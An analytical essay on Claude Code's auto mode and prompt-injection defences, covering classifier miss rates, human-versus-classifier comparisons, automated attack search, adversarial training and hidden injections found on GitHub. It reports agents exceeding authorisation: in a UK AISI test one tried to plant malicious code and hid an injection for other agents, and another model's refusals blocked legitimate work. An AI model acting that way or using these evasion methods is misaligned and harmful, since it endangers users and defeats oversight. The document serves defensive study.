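In auto mode, classifiers decide instead of the user. Anthropic released a preview in March 2026 and the general version in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From August 14 it was the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

1. A probe scans everything the agent reads from files, web pages and tools. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning before the agent sees it.
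2. The agent chooses an action. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no further check, since the user can review and undo the edits.
3. A fast classifier looks at any riskier action and gives a one-word verdict, leaning towards blocking.
4. If the verdict is to block, the classifier looks at the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. The agent learns why its action was blocked and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

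The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the outside material or the agent's explanations. An attacker's text and a misled agent's explanations therefore cannot influence it directly. However, the classifier also cannot determine where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels a job, for example, it may have looked up the job's number or made it up.

Anthropic tested an early version on real actions by its staff's agents and on artificial attempts to steal data. "Overreaching" actions are dangerous ones that go beyond what the user authorised.

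| Check | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real) | Data thefts missed (1,000 artificial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The miss rate for overreaching actions was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

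besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with a much worse result. In 128 scenarios, an early auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's permissions, or 81%. Among the kinds of action that the classifier checks, it still missed 70%. The testers used a language model, with human verification, to decide which actions went too far, while most of Anthropic's 52 cases presumably had a clearer label, since an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The gap may therefore partly reflect different standards.

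### People and auto mode on the same dangerous commands

In August, Anthropic published a comparison with human reviewers. It had hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew to be a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request for approval showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two objected, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

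| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Asking a person to approve every command that auto mode allows would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than a programmer working on a real project. But they also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, and a similar decline is likely in real work. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. The study compares auto mode with typical users, and Anthropic had said the early version was arguably a step back for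 anyone who reviews every action carefully.

A lower miss rate per action does not guarantee less harm overall, because auto mode lets agents do more. The expected number of harmful actions that get through is

actions taken × share that are harmful × share of those missed

The testers missed 910 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116, so an agent in auto mode could take nearly eight times as many actions before causing the same expected harm. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, an increase far too small to offset the lower miss rate if the share of harmful actions stays the same.

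Two other results support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task. In the other result, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of these attacks, the miss rate across all of them fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed.

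### What zero in 720 shows

Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from the company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each without showing them to Anthropic beforehand. A successful attack would have leaked private data, committed fraud or tricked the user into giving up a password. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

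Anthropic does not state whether each model faced 720 attempts or the three shared them, at 240 each, but the other published figures suggest 720 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an attack success rate of 19.03% without checks, which matches 137 of 720 but no whole number out of 240. With Codex's own automatic review, its rate was 5.83%, or 42 of 720. Claude models without auto mode averaged 0.09%, which fits two successes in 2,160 attempts.

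The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. If auto mode had no effect and attempts were independent, there would still be about a 14% chance of seeing no successes in 2,160 further attempts. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but it provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

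Zero successes also do not mean a success rate of zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 720, the bound is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not ten separate tests, because a model that recognises an attack once will usually recognise it again. If all ten runs always gave the same result, the real sample would be 72 scenarios, and the bound would be about 4%. The truth probably lies between these extremes. Statisticians often estimate the effective sample size as

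720 / (1 + 9ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the results of one scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0.5, the 720 attempts are worth about 131 independent ones, and the bound is about 2.3%. Testing three models does not help much, since all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

At a 0.4% success rate, an attacker would need about 170 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success, compared with 17 at a 4% success rate.

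Both bounds assume that future attacks will come from the same mixture as the tested ones, but attackers choose what to send, so neither bound covers new kinds of attack. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode or the three models in the results. The test was therefore closer to a static test than to the adaptive tests that broke twelve published defences. The test also excluded the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

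Attackers had more freedom in the public challenge to extract a secret from an assistant by email. In June 2026 Willison reported that about 2,000 people had made the 6,000 failed attempts. Fernando Irarrázaval, who ran the challenge, built the assistant on OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.6 and gave it a few lines of instructions not to reveal secrets or run commands in response to an email. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.05%. Counting each person as one attempt raises the bound to 0.15%.

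These attempts were probably more varied than ten runs of one scenario, but they all targeted one secret in one assistant. Each person made only three attempts on average, which gave them little chance to learn from failure. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the strongest defences that relied on the model withstood one persistent automated attacker for 247 to 277 rounds before leaking nearly everything, so a 200-round test would have made them look secure.

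Attacks on the same products have succeeded in other tests. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that standard injections succeeded in seven of 30 cases against Codex (23.3%) and five of 30 against Claude Code (16.7%). These counts are too small to show which product is safer. Its other experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older than the models Trajectory Labs tested, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict.

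### The argument for isolating agents

Within three weeks of Anthropic's August announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a different kind of attack on Claude Code that by his account worked 80% of the time with auto mode on. Rehberger and Willison both conclude that an agent that might attract an attacker should run in a container or virtual machine, a sealed-off environment on the computer, with limited network access and without the user's passwords and keys. A hijacked agent could still damage the project it was working on, but it would have little to steal and few places to send stolen data. Like the protection by design that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends, isolation does not depend on anyone recognising the attack.

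Anthropic points out that users have to configure isolation for each new ability, and that any task requiring the network or the host computer breaks it. Many users who found approval requests tiresome would probably not maintain it. Users can also combine isolation with auto mode, and Anthropic advises them to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute accidentally showed what agents can do without network limits. It was testing them on hacking exercises, with internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. According to Willison, the institute found 19 instances in 122 attempts in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, apparently because it thought the project was part of the exercise. It also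 hid a prompt injection for other coding agents in a bug report. The institute knows of no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to use prompt injection, so an injection found in the wild may now come from an agent that was not instructed to write one.

### AI that searches for attacks

Researchers have also deliberately used agents to find attacks. In *Claudini*, from March 2026, agents were given a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and repeatedly tried to improve on them. One target was an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best new algorithm got past this classifier 80% of the time on 40 dangerous requests that the agents had not seen, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier algorithm. Another independent run reached 75%.

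The 80% figure is slightly inflated because it is the best score among up to 100 candidates tested on the same 40 requests. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known methods, and agents without the library did much worse. The attacks also needed white-box access, so nobody could run them directly against a closed model. Still, algorithms developed on three small, unrelated models succeeded every time against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist injection. The best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time against that model.

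Finished attacks may not transfer between models as easily as the algorithms that generate them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* cites a large competition in which attacks were hard to transfer between open models and the leading closed ones.

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a research agent look for explanations of why attacks work and keep those that repeated tests confirmed. They then allowed only one attack attempt on each new case. The average success rate was 47.0%, against 32.8% for the strongest of five rival search methods. They also replayed the attacks published with each set of tests. The table averages the results for Claude Code and Codex.

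| Tests | Who attacks | *Agent Hacks Agents* | Strongest rival search | Published attacks, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | The user | 76.1% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn | An outsider, through material the agent reads | 22.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| DTap | Both kinds | 42.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Average (one rival throughout) | | 47.0% | 32.8% | 37.0% |

Replaying published attacks, with no search at all, worked better on average than any of the rival searches. The new method beat replaying by about 10 percentage points overall but showed no gain on DTap. Part of its lead over the rivals came from a stronger research model. When Mao and colleagues gave every method they could the same model, the new method tied with the best rival on AgentHazard and led by one point on DTap and almost 11 points on AgentDyn.

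The names Claude Code and Codex are also misleading here, because the researchers ran both programs with models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek instead of the models their makers supply. The figures show that the search works, but not how often it would work on the products most people use.

### Training on the attacks found

Defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses before release and train the agent to resist. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice among developers. OpenAI, for example, has an automated attacker for its browser agent, and Anthropic uses one to look for gaps in its weapons filters. Mao and colleagues wrote a patch for each family of weakness, such as a check that a user who claims authority has it. Together, the patches cut the attack success rate on AgentHazard by 41 percentage points, to 35%, in a static test that only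 replayed the old attacks.

He and colleagues tested whether an attacker with more successes supplies better training material. They used two existing automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and two small open models. PISmith found more successful attacks on both models. They trained each model on each attacker's collection of attacks, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating good behaviour, and then attacked it in three new ways, two of them adaptive. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks, and includes a third collection from their own attacker, PIPETTE.

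| Model and training | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's larger collection | PIPETTE's collection, larger still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Each rate comes from only 40 cases, so a single case changes it by 2.5 percentage points. Two of the three differences are just one or two cases, while the third, in the first row, is eight. The results support the claim that more attacks do not reliably give a better defence, but not that more attacks make it worse, since PIPETTE's collection was the largest and gave the best defence every time.

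He and colleagues think variety explains the difference. An automated attacker that finds one trick can keep getting rewarded for repeating it in new words, and a model trained on thousands of versions of that trick learns to resist only that one. PIPETTE's attacker gets extra reward for successes that its earlier tricks do not explain. To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model grade, from 0 to 1, how well the tricks in each collection explained a set of unseen attacks. PIPETTE's scored about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama, while RL-Hammer's levelled off at about 0.20 and 0.35. These scores fit the explanation, but the collections also differed in size and sampling method.

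Training can also make an agent less useful. Imitation on the two older collections cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40% to about 16%, which may account for some of its apparent safety. In reinforcement learning, the agent earns

reward = (1 if it completes the user's task, otherwise 0) × (0 if it carries out the attacker's task, otherwise 1)

An agent that gives up out of caution scores zero, exactly like one that obeys the attacker, so the reward does not tell it which mistake it made. PIPETTE therefore also scores every token the agent writes when an injection is present:

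score(token) = ln [ p(token | told to ignore the injection) / p(token | told to obey it) ]

A positive score means the token is more typical of an agent that ignores the injection. The developer can compute the score during training because they know where the injection is. Ordinary task completion stayed close to the original level on all four models that He and colleagues tested with the full method.

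In the adaptive tests, an attacker with about 250 attempts per case succeeded against the trained models in at most 10% of cases. The rate against one of them, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B, had been 92.5% before training. But the attacking model had only 4 billion weights, and a stronger attacker might find tricks that PIPETTE missed.

### Injections found in the wild

Laboratory tests cannot show how often anyone attempts these attacks. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub, the site where many programmers store and discuss their code. Anyone with an account can file a fault report there, and many projects now have agents that read and sort the reports. Nakibly and Babo looked for text that the site does not display to people but that an agent receives. In 142.7 million reports, proposed changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026,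 they found 2,281 pieces of hidden text meant for AI:

| Purpose | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as its language or tone | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

About one in 3.3 million items was an attack. Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal passwords, keys or other secrets, 16 tried to use the agent for a side job, and eight tried to falsify its verdict on a report or a change. Many attackers chose their targets carefully. Nineteen attacks were on projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and nine named the target agent's own tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up. One account filed 11 of the 43 attacks on one day, so there were fewer attackers than attacks.

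Automatic classifiers and a check for standard forms left 1,019 of the 4.9 million items with hidden text labelled as attacks. Human reviewers confirmed 32 of these. Because attacks were so rare, 97% of the classifiers' alarms were false, even though they had wrongly flagged only about one item in 5,000. The reviewers found the other 11 attacks among items the classifiers had put in a different category.

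It is unclear how many of the attackers were criminals. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of flaws. The accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack, so most of them were not throwaway accounts. Nakibly and Babo excluded declared, harmless tests but counted the rest, because a thief could use the same services and the victim could not tell the difference.

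They replayed all 43 attacks against five recent models with simulated tools, but did not measure whether any had succeeded at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, carried out eight wholly or in part. The other four models carried out none, though zero in 43 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 cases, which stopped both the attack and the legitimate work. Companies tend to choose small, fast models for sorting every new report, so the agents most exposed to attacks may run on the most vulnerable models.

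The count is a minimum, since it leaves out visible injections and those in program code. Wider surveys that Nakibly and Babo summarise found a similar mixture of motives. One found about 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, many meant to disrupt AI systems, protect content or improve somebody's reputation. Google reported a rise in malicious injection attempts on the web between late 2025 and early 2026. Another study found hidden injections in about 1% of real CVs.

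Removing all hidden text before the agent reads a report stopped every attack in the replay. It would also remove the hidden notes that projects write for their own agents, a use of hidden text that grew fivefold between June and September 2026. Nakibly and Babo expect attackers to start forging these notes, because anyone who can comment can write one. They found 47 notes, in ten projects, that record an approval or a skipped check, but no attack that copied a project's real format. They recommend that agents check who wrote a note before acting on it, and that agents reading strangers' reports have no access to secrets.
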